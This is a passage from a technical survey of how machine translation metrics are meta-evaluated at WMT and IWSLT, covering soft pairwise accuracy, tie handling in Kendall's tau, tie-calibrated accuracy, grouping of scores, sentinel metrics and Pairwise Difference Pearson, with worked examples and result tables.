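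IWSLT, a yearly conference on spoken language translation, has since adopted SPA to score metrics at the system level in its *Speech Translation Metrics track*. WMT also kept a version of it in 2026. *Hy-MT3* reports that the best official entry on the eight main language pairs, a prompted Gemini 3.6 Flash, reached 0.924, compared with 0.890 for chrF and 0.862 for COMET-22.

Those last two figures are much higher than the previous year's 0.789 and 0.709. Because chrF and COMET-22 are fixed programs, the rise must come from the languages, the systems, the ratings or the details of the calculation. Soft pairwise accuracy scores, like PA scores, are comparable only on the same data.

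### What a p-value leaves out

In their 2026 paper, Gao and colleagues call SPA a heuristic because p-values are neither effect sizes nor calibrated probabilities. A p-value of 0.02 means that 2% of the shuffles, made on the assumption that the systems are equally good, produced a difference at least as large as the one observed. It does not mean that the first system has a 98% chance of being better. Thompson and colleagues use the p-values only as an approximate level of confidence and make no claim about the true significance of any comparison. Using p-values also makes SPA harder to interpret than PA, because an SPA of 0.75 does not mean that the metric got 75% of the pairs right.

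A p-value also doesn't measure how much better one system is. With enough segments, a 1-point difference and a 30-point difference both have p-values close to 0. In the previous section's example with four systems, PA gave 0.5 both to the metric that reversed the three good systems and to the one that put the worst system first. SPA would also give both metrics 0.5 on a very large test set. On a smaller one, the human ratings would not clearly separate the top three systems, and SPA could penalize the first metric less. SPA therefore restores some of the sensitivity to the size of differences that WMT lost when it dropped Pearson's r, but how much depends on the number of segments.

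Suppose one system is truly 1 point better than another, and the average difference is 1 point in both the human ratings and a metric's scores. The difference varies from segment to segment, with a standard deviation of 20 points in the human ratings but only 5 in the metric's scores. The table gives the approximate p-values for each.

| Segments | Human p | Metric p | Credit under SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
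| 100 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.16 | below 0.01 | 0.84 |
| 1,600 | 0.02 | below 0.01 | 0.98 |

This metric is right about which system is better and by how much. It still loses 0.29 of a point on the smallest test set, only because its scores are less noisy than the ratings. A noisier metric that matched the raters' uncertainty would get full credit. As the human evidence grows, the loss shrinks and SPA approaches PA. But WMT has been moving towards less human evidence. Lavie and colleagues note that the 2025 task had longer segments than earlier years, and therefore fewer of them per language pair.

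The seriousness of this problem depends on whether a metric's statistical confidence is justified. The permutation test only accounts for chance in which segments are in the test set. If a metric consistently favours one system's style, adding segments will increase its statistical confidence without making it more accurate. Gao and colleagues found clear signs of this with GEMBA. They repeatedly sampled segments, computed 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two systems from GEMBA's scores alone, and checked whether the intervals contained the difference in human ratings over the full dataset. Only about 30% did. Some of those misses may be harmless for ranking, since a metric can exaggerate the difference between two systems and still rank them correctly.

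There is similar evidence from programs that predict how listeners would rate cleaned-up recordings of speech. *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences* (2026) classified each comparison of two systems as a win, a tie or a loss. (MOS is the mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings.) In 20.6% of comparisons, one of the programs, NISQA, separated two systems that listeners had tied, while it made the opposite error in only 4.0%. Most of the six programs showed the same imbalance. SPA's penalty for excess certainty therefore probably applies to real overconfidence more often than to an unusually precise metric, but the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

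### Metrics that are not averages

WMT's version of the permutation test treats a system's score as the average of its segment scores. This is wrong for BLEU and chrF, which add up the matches over the whole test set before dividing, so long segments count for more. For example, if a four-word translation has four words in common with its reference and a 40-word translation has ten, the average share of matching words is (100% + 25%) / 2 = 62.5%, but pooling the counts gives 14 words out of 44, or 32%.

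Lavie and colleagues call the averaging technically incorrect and list it as a problem for several submitted metrics too. They keep it because it makes the resampling faster. Speed matters because a test between metrics needs the p-values repeatedly, and Thompson and colleagues report that each one takes about 40 milliseconds with a standard software library. They cut the time by a factor of more than a thousand by using the same shuffles for every pair of systems. The correct calculation for BLEU would keep each segment's counts, swap those, and recompute the score after every shuffle.

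The error seems to have had little effect in 2025. PA uses each metric's real system-level score, without this kind of averaging, and it differed from SPA by only 0.003 for BLEU and 0.006 for chrF. However, the two statistics also differ in other ways that could have hidden an effect, so this is not proof.

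## How should tied scores be counted?

PA and SPA compare the averages of whole systems, which are almost never exactly equal. Individual translations often get equal scores, so a segment-level meta-metric needs a rule for ties. If an expert finds no errors in two translations of the same sentence, a metric that scores both 0.90 agrees with the expert, while one that scores them 0.91 and 0.88 does not. Until 2023, none of WMT's segment-level rank statistics gave credit for correctly predicting a tie.

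Deutsch and colleagues counted the ties in WMT's 2022 data, comparing only translations of the same segment. The table shows the share of pairs with equal scores.

| Source of the scores | English–German | English–Russian | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings (MQM) | 53% | 44% | 42% |
| Human ratings, both translations error-free | 40% | 29% | 32% |
| GEMBA with GPT-4 | 69.6% | 60.1% | 46.9% |
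| GEMBA with GPT-3.5 | 60.3% | 50.9% | 56.6% |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | 80.8% | 39.6% |
| COMET-22 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Most ties in human scores are between two error-free translations. The rest arise because MQM adds up a few fixed penalties, so any two translations with one major error each get the same score. Dividing the penalty by the length of the translation, as the company Unbabel does, breaks few ties, because error-free translations still have a penalty of zero. For English–Russian, it lowered the share of ties only from 44% to 37%. Ties will probably become more common as systems improve and produce more error-free translations.

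Metrics differ much more than raters do in how often they give tied scores. Metric-X (an early version of MetricX) and COMET-22 are regression models that predict a decimal number, so they almost never give the same score twice. MaTESe is a trained model that marks errors and adds up penalties, as an MQM rater would. GEMBA's language models could give any score from 0 to 100 but tend to use only a few values.

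### Variants of Kendall's τ

With ties, there are five kinds of pair. C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, as before. Tₕ is the number of pairs tied only in the human scores, Tₘ the number tied only in the metric's scores, and Tₕₘ the number tied in both.

The table shows the points each statistic gives for each kind of pair. Every statistic except τb and τc is the total points divided by the number of pairs not left out. The last row is the accuracy measure that Deutsch and colleagues proposed as a replacement.

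| Statistic | Years at WMT | Concordant | Discordant | Only humans tie | Only metric ties | Both tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τa | none | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| τb | 2021–2022 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| τc | none | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WMT's 2010 version | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | 1 | −1 | left out | −1 | left out |
| WMT's 2013 version | 2013 | 1 | −1 | left out | left out | left out |
| WMT's 2014 version | 2014–2016 | 1 | −1 | left out | 0 | left out |
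| acc_eq | from 2023, with calibration | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 2010 version, for example, is (C − D − Tₘ) / (C + D + Tₘ). τb and τc have special divisors, which let them reach 1 and −1 even when there are ties:

τb = (C − D) / √( (C + D + Tₕ) × (C + D + Tₘ) )

τc = 2(C − D) / ( n² × (k − 1)/k )

Here n is the number of translations, and k is the number of distinct human scores or distinct metric scores, whichever is smaller.

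WMT left out human ties in 2010 because the organisers did not want to penalize a metric for a small difference between translations that the raters had tied. In 2017, they used only pairs with a large gap in direct assessment scores, so that they could trust the human order. But WMT has since used MQM ratings from expert translators, and Deutsch and colleagues argue that a tie in these ratings is much more likely to mean equal quality.

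Their example has six translations with human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. A coarse metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which correctly ties the first four but swaps the last two. A fine metric scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which puts the last two in the right order but gives different scores to the first four, which the human scores tie.

There are 15 pairs. The coarse metric has C = 8, D = 1 and Tₕₘ = 6, so it gets one pair wrong. The fine metric has C = 9 and Tₕ = 6, so it gets six wrong.

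| Statistic | Coarse metric | Fine metric |
|---|---|---|
| τa | 7/15 = 0.47 | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| τb | 7/9 = 0.78 | 9/√135 = 0.77 |
| τc | 14/24 = 0.58 | 18/24 = 0.75 |
| WMT's 2010, 2013 and 2014 versions | 7/9 = 0.78 | 9/9 = 1.00 |
| acc_eq | 14/15 = 0.93 | 9/15 = 0.60 |

(Deutsch and colleagues print τc without the factor of 2, which halves both values but doesn't change their order.) Only acc_eq scores the coarse metric clearly higher. All three WMT versions give the fine metric a perfect score, the same as a metric that copied the human scores exactly, because they leave out the six pairs the fine metric got wrong.

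### How a metric can gain from ties

Some of these rules raise a metric's score for changes that make it no better. The 2010 version gives −1 when the metric ties a pair that the raters did not tie. Breaking that tie at random would give 1 half the time and −1 the other half, for an average of 0. When Deutsch and colleagues broke MaTESe's ties at random on the English–German data, its score rose from −0.459 to about 0.15. COMET-22, which has few ties to break, gained only about 0.005.

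The 2013 version has the opposite weakness. It leaves out any pair that the metric ties, so a metric can improve its score by tying pairs it would otherwise get wrong.

A similar problem affects whole segments. WMT has usually computed τ separately for each segment, over its dozen or so translations, and then averaged across segments. If a metric gives all of a segment's translations the same score, τb is zero divided by zero. Software returns NaN ("not a number"), and in practice the segment drops out of the average. Suppose a metric has a τb of 0.6 on one segment and −0.2 on another, for an average of 0.2. If it gave every translation of the second segment the same score, its average would rise to 0.6.

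Deutsch and colleagues showed that this works on real data. They sorted Metric-X's scores into a small number of equal-width buckets and replaced each score with its bucket number. This discards information, but τb rose substantially because many difficult segments dropped out.

The problem had already affected the 2022 comparison, even though no one was trying to exploit it. MaTESe's τb for English–German was 0.281, slightly above Metric-X's 0.270. But MaTESe's figure covered only 773 segments, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 segments, Metric-X scored 0.296.

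Counting undefined values as 0 doesn't solve this, because it penalizes a metric for tying all of a segment's translations even when the raters did the same. Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ are undefined in the same cases. The problem is still relevant because the IWSLT 2026 metrics task averages τb over source segments (*Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, 2026).

### Accuracy with calibrated ties

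The proposed replacement, acc_eq, is the share of all pairs that the metric gets right, where a correctly predicted tie counts as right:

acc_eq = (C + Tₕₘ) / (C + D + Tₕ + Tₘ + Tₕₘ)

It is always defined and counts every pair. Breaking ties at random is riskier than under the 2010 version, because it can turn a correct tie into an error.

On its own, however, acc_eq unfairly penalizes metrics that produce decimal scores, which rarely tie. Metric-X scored only 0.325 on the English–German data because it could get almost no credit for the 53% of pairs that the raters tied. A constant metric, which gives every translation the same score, got 0.534.

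Deutsch and colleagues therefore added tie calibration. It chooses a threshold, ε (epsilon), and treats two translations as tied if their metric scores differ by no more than ε. The procedure finds the best ε for each metric:

1. List all the pairs to compare, with the gap between their metric scores.
2. Sort the pairs from the smallest gap to the largest.
3. Start with ε = 0, so that only exact ties count, and compute acc_eq.
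4. Raise ε to the next gap in the list, turn the pairs with that gap into ties, and update acc_eq.
5. Repeat step 4 to the end of the list, and keep the ε that gave the highest acc_eq.

In an invented example, raters found no errors in translations A, B and C of a segment, and one major error in translation D. The metric's scores for A to D are 0.91, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.79. With ε = 0, the metric is right on the three pairs that include D and wrong on the other three, so acc_eq is 3/6.

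| Pair | Gap in metric score | Human judgement | acc_eq with ε at this gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.03 | tied | 4/6 |
| B and C | 0.04 | tied | 5/6 |
| C and D | 0.05 | C better | 4/6 |
| A and C | 0.07 | tied | 5/6 |
| B and D | 0.09 | B better | 4/6 |
| A and D | 0.12 | A better | 3/6 |

The highest value is 5/6, which the procedure first reaches at ε = 0.04. A real test set uses one ε for all segments, so a threshold that suits one segment may be too wide for another.

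Sorting takes most of the time. If each of n translations is compared with every other, the running time grows in proportion to n² log n. The 2022 English–German data had a manageable 120,000 pairs when only translations of the same segment were compared, but 169 million when translations of different segments were compared too. For sets that large, Deutsch and colleagues search only a random sample of the pairs. Even with a 10% sample, the accuracy was within 0.0001 of the exact value.

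### Effect on the 2022 rankings

The table shows segment-level results for English–German, with each metric's rank out of 18 in brackets. REUSE is one of the weaker metrics submitted that year.

| Metric | τb | WMT's 2010 version | acc_eq | acc_eq after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.270 (4) | 0.381 (1) | 0.325 (11) | 0.605 (1) |
| COMET-22 | 0.258 (5) | 0.366 (2) | 0.325 (12) | 0.594 (3) |
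| MaTESe | 0.281 (2) | −0.459 (16) | 0.582 (1) | 0.582 (4) |
| GEMBA with GPT-4 | 0.322 (1) | −0.367 (15) | 0.567 (3) | 0.573 (6) |
| GEMBA with GPT-3.5 | 0.209 (8) | −0.344 (14) | 0.509 (5) | 0.545 (15) |
| REUSE | −0.074 (18) | −0.134 (13) | 0.319 (13) | 0.534 (17) |
| Constant metric | 0.000 (17) | −1.000 (18) | 0.534 (4) | 0.534 (18) |

GEMBA with GPT-4 ranked first under τb and 15th under the 2010 version only because the two statistics treat ties differently. After calibration, it ranked sixth. MaTESe and the constant metric gained nothing from calibration, while Metric-X gained 0.28.

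The constant metric's 0.534, the share of pairs that the raters tied, is also the lowest score any metric can get, because a large enough ε ties every pair. REUSE gets 0.534 even though its τb is negative. All 17 real metrics score between 0.534 and 0.605, so small differences matter more than they seem to.

The constant metric's score varies between datasets, so a tie-calibrated accuracy is hard to interpret without that score. Metric-X scored almost the same for English–German (0.605) and English–Russian (0.606), but it beat the constant metric by only 7 points for English–German and by 16 points for English–Russian, where the constant metric scored 0.444.

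A single accuracy figure also does not show which pairs a metric gets right. COMET-22 was much better at predicting ties than at ordering the pairs the raters had not tied. Deutsch and colleagues suggest reporting the two separately, for instance with the share of the metric's ties that are also human ties, Tₕₘ / (Tₕₘ + Tₘ), and the share of human ties that the metric also ties, Tₕₘ / (Tₕₘ + Tₕ).

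The next year, WMT replaced Kendall's τ with tie-calibrated accuracy, which made up a quarter of each metric's final score (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2023, *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*). This made significance testing harder, because the usual test swaps scores between two metrics at random 1,000 times, and each swap would require two new values of ε. Freitag and colleagues instead chose ε once per metric, marked each pair as right or wrong, and swapped those marks, which they found to be a reasonable approximation.

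### Fitting ε to the test data

Choosing ε to maximize the score on the test data is normally bad practice, but Deutsch and colleagues defend it here because every metric gets the same treatment. The aim is to compare metrics on one dataset, and ε is not meant to be reused elsewhere.

The tie threshold ε often could not be reused on new data. For BLEURT-20, a trained metric, ε was chosen on WMT's 2021 data and applied to the 2022 data, and vice versa. For English–German, ε differed by 0.03 between the years, and using the other year's value changed the accuracy by about 2%. For Chinese–English, the thresholds did not transfer. The best ε for 2021 was close to zero, probably because the raters tied only 23% of pairs that year, compared with 41% in 2022. A developer therefore can't assume that a published ε is the smallest difference that matters on new data.

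Calibrated ties can also be inconsistent. In the example above, an ε of 0.04 makes A tie with B and B tie with C, but leaves A better than C. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that pairwise significance tests have the same problem. The inconsistency doesn't matter when the only aim is to count correct pairs, but it means the calibrated judgements can't always be turned into a ranked list of translations.

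### The advantage of continuous scores

A more serious objection is that calibration doesn't treat all metrics equally. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) compared continuous metrics, which can give any value in a range, with discrete metrics, which use only a few values. Calibration can add ties to a metric's scores but can't remove any, so a continuous metric can end up with almost any number of ties, while a discrete metric can't have fewer than it started with.

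They tested this with MaTESe and GEMBA-MQM, a version of GEMBA that lists errors and adds up penalties. They made a copy of each metric and added random noise to the copy's scores. The noise was too small to reverse the order of two different scores, so it only put tied translations in a random order. A fair measure should not rank the noisy copy above the original.

Perrella and colleagues then varied the share of human ties in WMT's 2023 Chinese–English data from its original 24% by removing tied or untied pairs at random. When human ties were rare, the noisy copies did significantly better than the originals. With no human ties, the noisy copy of GEMBA-MQM ranked second, while GEMBA-MQM itself ranked second to last. As ties became more common, their results converged.

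Noise helps a discrete metric because it allows the metric's ties to be either broken or kept. Suppose the raters also tied a share p of the pairs that the metric ties. Keeping the ties gets p of these pairs right, while breaking them at random gets about half of the others right, or (1 − p)/2. Breaking them is therefore better whenever p is below one third. The noisy copy can produce either result, because an ε slightly larger than the noise restores the original ties, whereas the discrete metric has no way to break them.

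As this explanation predicts, the best ε for both discrete metrics stayed at exactly 0 until human ties reached 39% of pairs, while the best ε for the continuous metrics kept changing. Similar tie rates occur in practice. According to Perrella and colleagues, human ties made up 15% to 53% of pairs in WMT's MQM data from 2020 to 2023, depending on the year and language pair.

One remedy is to choose ε on separate data, which Perrella and colleagues tried by calibrating on 20% of the 2023 data and testing on the rest. The ranking became unstable when they changed the share of ties in the calibration data, and continuous metrics did badly when that share was far from the share in the test data. Using separate data can therefore put continuous metrics at a disadvantage instead of an advantage. Perrella and colleagues still prefer it because the two shares are not identical by design, but they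 say they have no clearly fair solution. They suggest it might be better to study what a given difference in a metric's score means and fix ε in advance.

### Later use and a possible alternative

Researchers have kept using tie-calibrated accuracy despite this criticism. *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone* (2025) adopts it from WMT's 2024 task, and *TermJudge* (2026), which introduces a metric for the translation of technical terms, reports it for single segments.

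*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025), co-written by one of acc_eq's inventors, proposes an alternative measure. It raises a different objection, that acc_eq, like PA and Kendall's τ, ignores the size of differences.

Their alternative, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), computes the difference in human score and the difference in metric score for every pair of translations of the same segment. It then pools these differences over all segments and computes Pearson's r between the human and metric differences.

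PDP needs no ε, because a tie is a difference of zero. It should also help with the problem with continuous metrics, although Dilanni and Deutsch do not present it as a solution to that. Adding tiny noise to a metric's scores would change the differences only slightly, so it would barely affect r.

Tie-calibrated accuracy and PDP gave quite different results on WMT's 2024 English–German data. Under tie-calibrated accuracy, BLEU and chrF both scored 0.431, almost the same as the 0.429 for a metric that gave all translations of a segment the same score. PDP separated the three metrics more clearly, with 0.151 for BLEU, 0.192 for chrF and 0 for the constant metric. A sentinel metric that was given only the translation, and so could not check its meaning against the source, ranked 6th of 26 under tie-calibrated accuracy and 16th under PDP.

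To find out why, Dilanni and Deutsch built an artificial metric for each MQM error category, which detected that category perfectly and ignored all others. Metrics for frequent errors tended to do best under tie-calibrated accuracy (a Spearman's ρ of 0.66 with the number of errors and 0.30 with their average penalty), while metrics for severe errors tended to do best under PDP (0.40 and 0.74). The better choice between the two measures depends on whether a user cares more about many small errors or a few serious ones.

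Like Pearson's r, PDP is also sensitive to extreme scores. When Dilanni and Deutsch changed a single score to an extreme value, PDP fell much more than tie-calibrated accuracy did, although PDP withstood ordinary random noise better. They consider sensitivity to extreme scores less serious than sensitivity to noise, because people can find extreme scores by inspecting the data and then cap them.

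## Which outputs should be compared with which?

Relative ranking, WMT's official method until 2016, allowed comparisons only between translations of the same source. Direct assessment and MQM give each translation its own score, so any two outputs can be compared, even a translation of a weather report with one of a short story. In WMT's 2022 English–German data, fewer than one in a thousand possible pairs are translations of the same text.

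### Three ways to pool the scores

Let hᵢⱼ and mᵢⱼ be the human and metric scores for system i's output on segment j, with N systems and M segments. A dot in place of an index means all its values, so h•ⱼ is the list of all systems' human scores on segment j. The coefficient c can be Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ or Kendall's τ.

| Grouping | Formula | Outputs in each coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| No grouping | c(h••, m••) | N × M |
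| Group-by-item | (1/M) Σⱼ c(h•ⱼ, m•ⱼ) | N |
| Group-by-system | (1/N) Σᵢ c(hᵢ•, mᵢ•) | M |

The names vary between papers. Gao and colleagues, in their 2024 study of correlation measures, call group-by-item "input level" and group-by-system "item level".

Each grouping suits a different use of a metric. Group-by-item suits a program that generates several candidate translations and keeps the best one, which is how IWSLT describes its own grouped statistic. Leaving outputs ungrouped suits someone who filters a large collection of translations by deleting everything below a fixed score, because this compares outputs across texts and systems. Group-by-system suits a company that runs a single translation system and wants its editors to correct the worst tenth of the output.

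WMT's organisers used no grouping in 2021, arguing that the other options gave only a partial view. They used all three options in 2022, and no grouping again for Pearson's r in 2023.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Three systems each translate an easy text and a hard one. One metric's scores depend only on how difficult the text is. Another ranks the systems correctly but doesn't give lower scores to the translations of the hard text, which are worse.

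| Text | System | Human score | Difficulty metric | Order metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 95 | 90 | 80 |
| Easy | B | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| Easy | C | 85 | 90 | 60 |
| Hard | A | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| Hard | B | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Hard | C | 40 | 50 | 60 |

Here is Pearson's r under each grouping, with undefined values counted as 0.

| Grouping | Difficulty metric | Order metric |
|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 0.95 | 0.29 |
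| Group-by-system | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Group-by-item | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The difficulty metric looks excellent without grouping because the human scores vary mostly between the two texts, but it would be useless for choosing between systems A, B and C on either text. Choosing by the order metric would give the right answer every time, but the metric would not help an editor find system A's worst output.

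### Metrics that cannot see what they are scoring

Real metrics can also correlate with human ratings because their scores reflect how hard the source text is to translate. Perrella and colleagues give the example of a metric that gives lower scores to translations with many names. If sentences with many names are harder to translate, their translations will be worse on average, and the metric will correlate with the human ratings even though names are not errors. The effect disappears among translations of the same source text, because they should all contain the same names.

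To measure the effect, Perrella and colleagues built sentinel metrics, which lack information that a real metric needs. One takes only the source text as input, one only the reference, and one only the translation (the candidate). All three are language models trained on WMT's human ratings from 2017 to 2022. The source-only and reference-only sentinels don't receive the translation they score, so they can learn only which texts tend to have low-rated translations. The candidate-only sentinel can assess fluency and grammar, but it can't check whether the meaning is right.

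They then added the sentinels to WMT's 2023 results. The table shows Pearson's r for Chinese–English, with ranks in brackets. Metrics can share a rank, and there are only 14 ranks under group-by-item, compared with 24 without grouping.

| Metric | No grouping | Group-by-system | Group-by-item |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET (ensemble) | 0.650 (1) | 0.610 (1) | 0.421 (2) |
| MetricX-23 | 0.625 (2) | 0.580 (2) | 0.373 (3) |
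| Candidate-only sentinel | 0.580 (3) | 0.578 (2) | 0.201 (11) |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.540 (4) | 0.561 (3) | 0.000 (14) |
| Reference-only sentinel | 0.506 (5) | 0.525 (4) | 0.000 (14) |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 (7) | 0.378 (9) | 0.434 (1) |
| COMET | 0.396 (9) | 0.345 (12) | 0.364 (4) |
| BLEU | 0.119 (19) | 0.093 (20) | 0.208 (11) |
| chrF | 0.063 (21) | 0.020 (22) | 0.263 (8) |

Without grouping, a sentinel program that never saw the translations beat COMET and GEMBA-MQM. Group-by-item necessarily put the source-only and reference-only sentinels at the bottom, because they give every translation of a text the same score. GEMBA-MQM rose from seventh to joint first. Perrella and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-4, the model behind it, was not specifically trained on human ratings and so had less opportunity to learn which texts get low ratings. The sentinels also fell in the other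 two language pairs, and when Kendall's τ replaced r.

Grouping also explained why Prism-src had a moderate segment-level correlation in that year's task but a negative one at the system level. When Perrella and colleagues grouped the Chinese–English translations by source, its segment-level r fell from 0.223 to 0.078, close to the sentinels' values, because most of the original correlation had come from differences between source texts.

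### Have trained metrics learned to recognise difficulty?

Only four metrics, all trained on human ratings, beat all the sentinels without grouping: xCOMET, MetricX-23, and the reference-free version of each. Perrella and colleagues found that these metrics correlated more closely with the source-only sentinel than with the raters. For xCOMET, the correlation was 0.750 with the sentinel and 0.650 with the raters.

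Metric scores should correlate somewhat with difficulty, because hard texts do get worse translations. The human ratings had a correlation of 0.540 with the source-only sentinel, so a metric that reproduced them exactly would have the same correlation. xCOMET's was much higher, at 0.750. Part of the gap may be due to noise in the human ratings, which lowers their correlation with any other set of scores. Perrella and colleagues also point out that the sentinels and the four metrics are similar kinds of model, trained in the same way on largely the same data, which probably makes their scores more alike.

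They found more direct evidence in the lengths of the translations. xCOMET almost never scored a translation above 0.9 if it was longer than 400 characters, although the raters considered many of these perfect or nearly perfect. Longer translations did have more errors on average, so marking them down improves an ungrouped correlation, even though it gives long translations without errors scores that are too low.

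A developer who uses such a metric to filter data might remove good translations of long or difficult texts and keep mediocre translations of easy ones. The bias matters less to a developer choosing between several translations of one text, because it affects them all about equally.

Perrella and colleagues recommended grouping by source, and WMT's organisers followed this advice for tie-calibrated accuracy in 2025. Metric designers can also train a metric to compare translations of the same source. In *PEAR*, Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post introduce a metric that takes a source and two translations and predicts which translation is better and by how much. They trained it on differences between human scores, and on WMT's 2024 data it beat closely matched metrics that score one translation at a time.

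### A metric that reads only the translation

Grouping doesn't eliminate the candidate-only sentinel, because its scores can differ between translations of the same text. For Chinese–English in 2023, it shared a rank with BLEU. For English–German, its grouped r was 0.396, higher than the 0.355 that Dilanni and Deutsch report for BERTScore on the same data.

Lavie and colleagues included sentinels at WMT25, where the segment-level statistic was tie-calibrated accuracy, grouped by item. Over the 14 language pairs with references, the source-only sentinel scored 0.193 and the candidate-only sentinel 0.494. COMETKiwi22, a trained reference-free metric that reads both the source and the translation, scored 0.484.

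The source-only sentinel ties all translations of a text, like the constant metric in the previous section, so its score of 0.193 should be the average share of human ties. A metric that ordered every pair at random would get half of the remaining pairs right and score about 0.40. The best metric, YiSi-1, scored 0.558. The candidate-only sentinel and COMETKiwi22 are therefore both a little over halfway between random ordering and the best result.

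The sentinel cannot check a translation's meaning against the source, yet it scored 0.010 higher than COMETKiwi22, enough to put it in a higher significance cluster. COMETKiwi22's score is therefore no evidence that it checks meaning against the source.

But the result does not show that COMETKiwi22 ignores the source. The two metrics could have similar totals while ranking different pairs correctly. Their training data also differed. COMETKiwi22's WMT ratings came from 2017 to 2019, while the sentinel's ran to 2022, and the more recent ratings may have made up for the sentinel's lack of source text.

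A sentinel metric that is given only the translation can often pick the better of two outputs from real systems. Fluency and accuracy often go together in these outputs, because a weak system tends to make both kinds of error. The sentinel is still not a usable metric, because it would have no way to penalize a fluent translation of the wrong text.

The statistic may also be part of the cause, since tie-calibrated accuracy tends to give higher scores to metrics that detect frequent errors than to those that detect severe ones.

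### Pairwise Difference Pearson

Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which the previous section introduced as an alternative treatment of ties, keeps the size of the differences while comparing only translations of the same text. For systems i and k on segment j,

PDP = Σ(hᵢⱼ − hₖⱼ)(mᵢⱼ − mₖⱼ) / √( Σ(hᵢⱼ − hₖⱼ)² × Σ(mᵢⱼ − mₖⱼ)² )

Each sum runs over all segments and all pairs of systems. It includes each pair twice, as i minus k and as k minus i, so the differences average zero and the formula doesn't need to subtract a mean.

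Dilanni and Deutsch prove that Pearson's r for a list of scores is the same as Pearson's r for all the pairwise differences between those scores. Ungrouped r is therefore a correlation of differences, nearly all of them between translations of different texts. PDP keeps only the differences between translations of the same text. If every system has a score on every segment, the same algebra gives an easier way to compute PDP, which is to subtract each segment's average from its scores and then calculate r over all the results.

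In the example with the easy and the hard text, PDP is 0 for the difficulty metric and 0.95 for the order metric. The order metric scores below 1 because the raters' differences between systems were twice as large on the hard text as on the easy one, while the metric's differences were the same on both.

Averaging a separate r for each segment would miss this, because r rescales every segment to the same spread. Suppose nine translations of a sentence are perfect and one has a misplaced comma. The segment's r then depends entirely on how the metric scores the comma, yet it counts as much in the average as the r from a segment where half the translations are nonsense. Under PDP, the comma has almost no influence because the difference in human score is tiny.

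Dilanni and Deutsch compared four statistics on 26 metrics from WMT's 2024 task, including the sentinels. The table shows part of their English–German results, again with ranks in brackets.

| Metric | r, no grouping | r, group-by-item | Tie-calibrated accuracy | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET | 0.459 (1) | 0.404 (2) | 0.530 (3) | 0.443 (1) |
| COMET-22 | 0.311 (9) | 0.381 (4) | 0.482 (11) | 0.322 (7) |
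| Candidate-only sentinel | 0.306 (10) | 0.298 (11) | 0.517 (6) | 0.223 (16) |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.262 (13) | 0.000 (25) | 0.429 (25) | 0.000 (25) |
| COMETKiwi | 0.229 (16) | 0.244 (17) | 0.467 (12) | 0.288 (11) |
| chrF | 0.142 (25) | 0.220 (20) | 0.431 (22) | 0.192 (21) |

PDP was the only one of the four to rank COMETKiwi above the candidate-only sentinel. This supports the idea that tie-calibrated accuracy also scored the sentinel too highly at WMT25, though nobody has published PDP scores for the two metrics on that data.

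The results for the other language pairs were less clear. For Japanese–Chinese, the candidate-only sentinel fell from 12th under tie-calibrated accuracy to 21st under PDP, but it ranked even lower, 22nd, under r grouped by item. For English–Spanish, it rose from 10th under tie-calibrated accuracy to 7th under PDP. Dilanni and Deutsch trust that result less because many of the Spanish translations had perfect human scores, which left few differences to measure.

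They also used extra rounds of human ratings from 2023, treating each round as a metric. Human raters can be expected to agree with each other more than an automatic metric agrees with them. For English–German, PDP ranked the two extra rounds first and second, while tie-calibrated accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth.

Dilanni and Deutsch also treated the human scores as a perfect metric and degraded them in controlled ways. When they shifted all the scores for a segment by the same random amount, only ungrouped r fell. When they raised all the scores of one system, PDP and ungrouped r fell less than the other two statistics. They consider PDP's smaller drop an advantage, because system-level statistics already detect bias towards one system.

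According to *Hy-MT3*, WMT's official segment-level statistic in 2026 was a "screen-based" version of PDP. The name probably means that it compares only translations that a rater saw on the same screen, three at a time. This would also remove differences between strict and lenient raters, since a strict rater lowers all three scores by similar amounts.

### The case for pooling everything

Gao and colleagues reached a different conclusion in their 2024 study. They judged their twelve measures by three criteria:

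- **Discriminative power** is the average p-value when a permutation test compares each pair of metrics. Lower is better.
- **Ranking consistency** is the split-half agreement described in the first section. Higher is better.
- **Sensitivity to granularity** is whether the correlation rises when a metric can give more distinct scores.

The table shows the first two criteria for Pearson's r and Kendall's τ, averaged over 30 datasets. "System averages" means ordinary system-level evaluation.

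| Grouping | Average p-value, r | Average p-value, τ | Consistency, r | Consistency, τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 0.107 | 0.125 | 0.774 | 0.753 |
| Group-by-item | 0.128 | 0.149 | 0.768 | 0.739 |
| Group-by-system | 0.168 | 0.192 | 0.653 | 0.618 |
| System averages | 0.136 | 0.381 | 0.698 | 0.486 |

To test how the number of possible scores affects correlation, they asked language models for the same score up to ten times and averaged the answers. A single answer on a scale from 1 to 5 has five possible values, while the average of three has 13, as many as the human scores in one of their datasets. They expected the correlation to rise at least until the metric had as many possible values as the human scores. It barely changed for system averages or for any measure that used Kendall's τ, but it rose for the others. They considered this lack of change a weakness.

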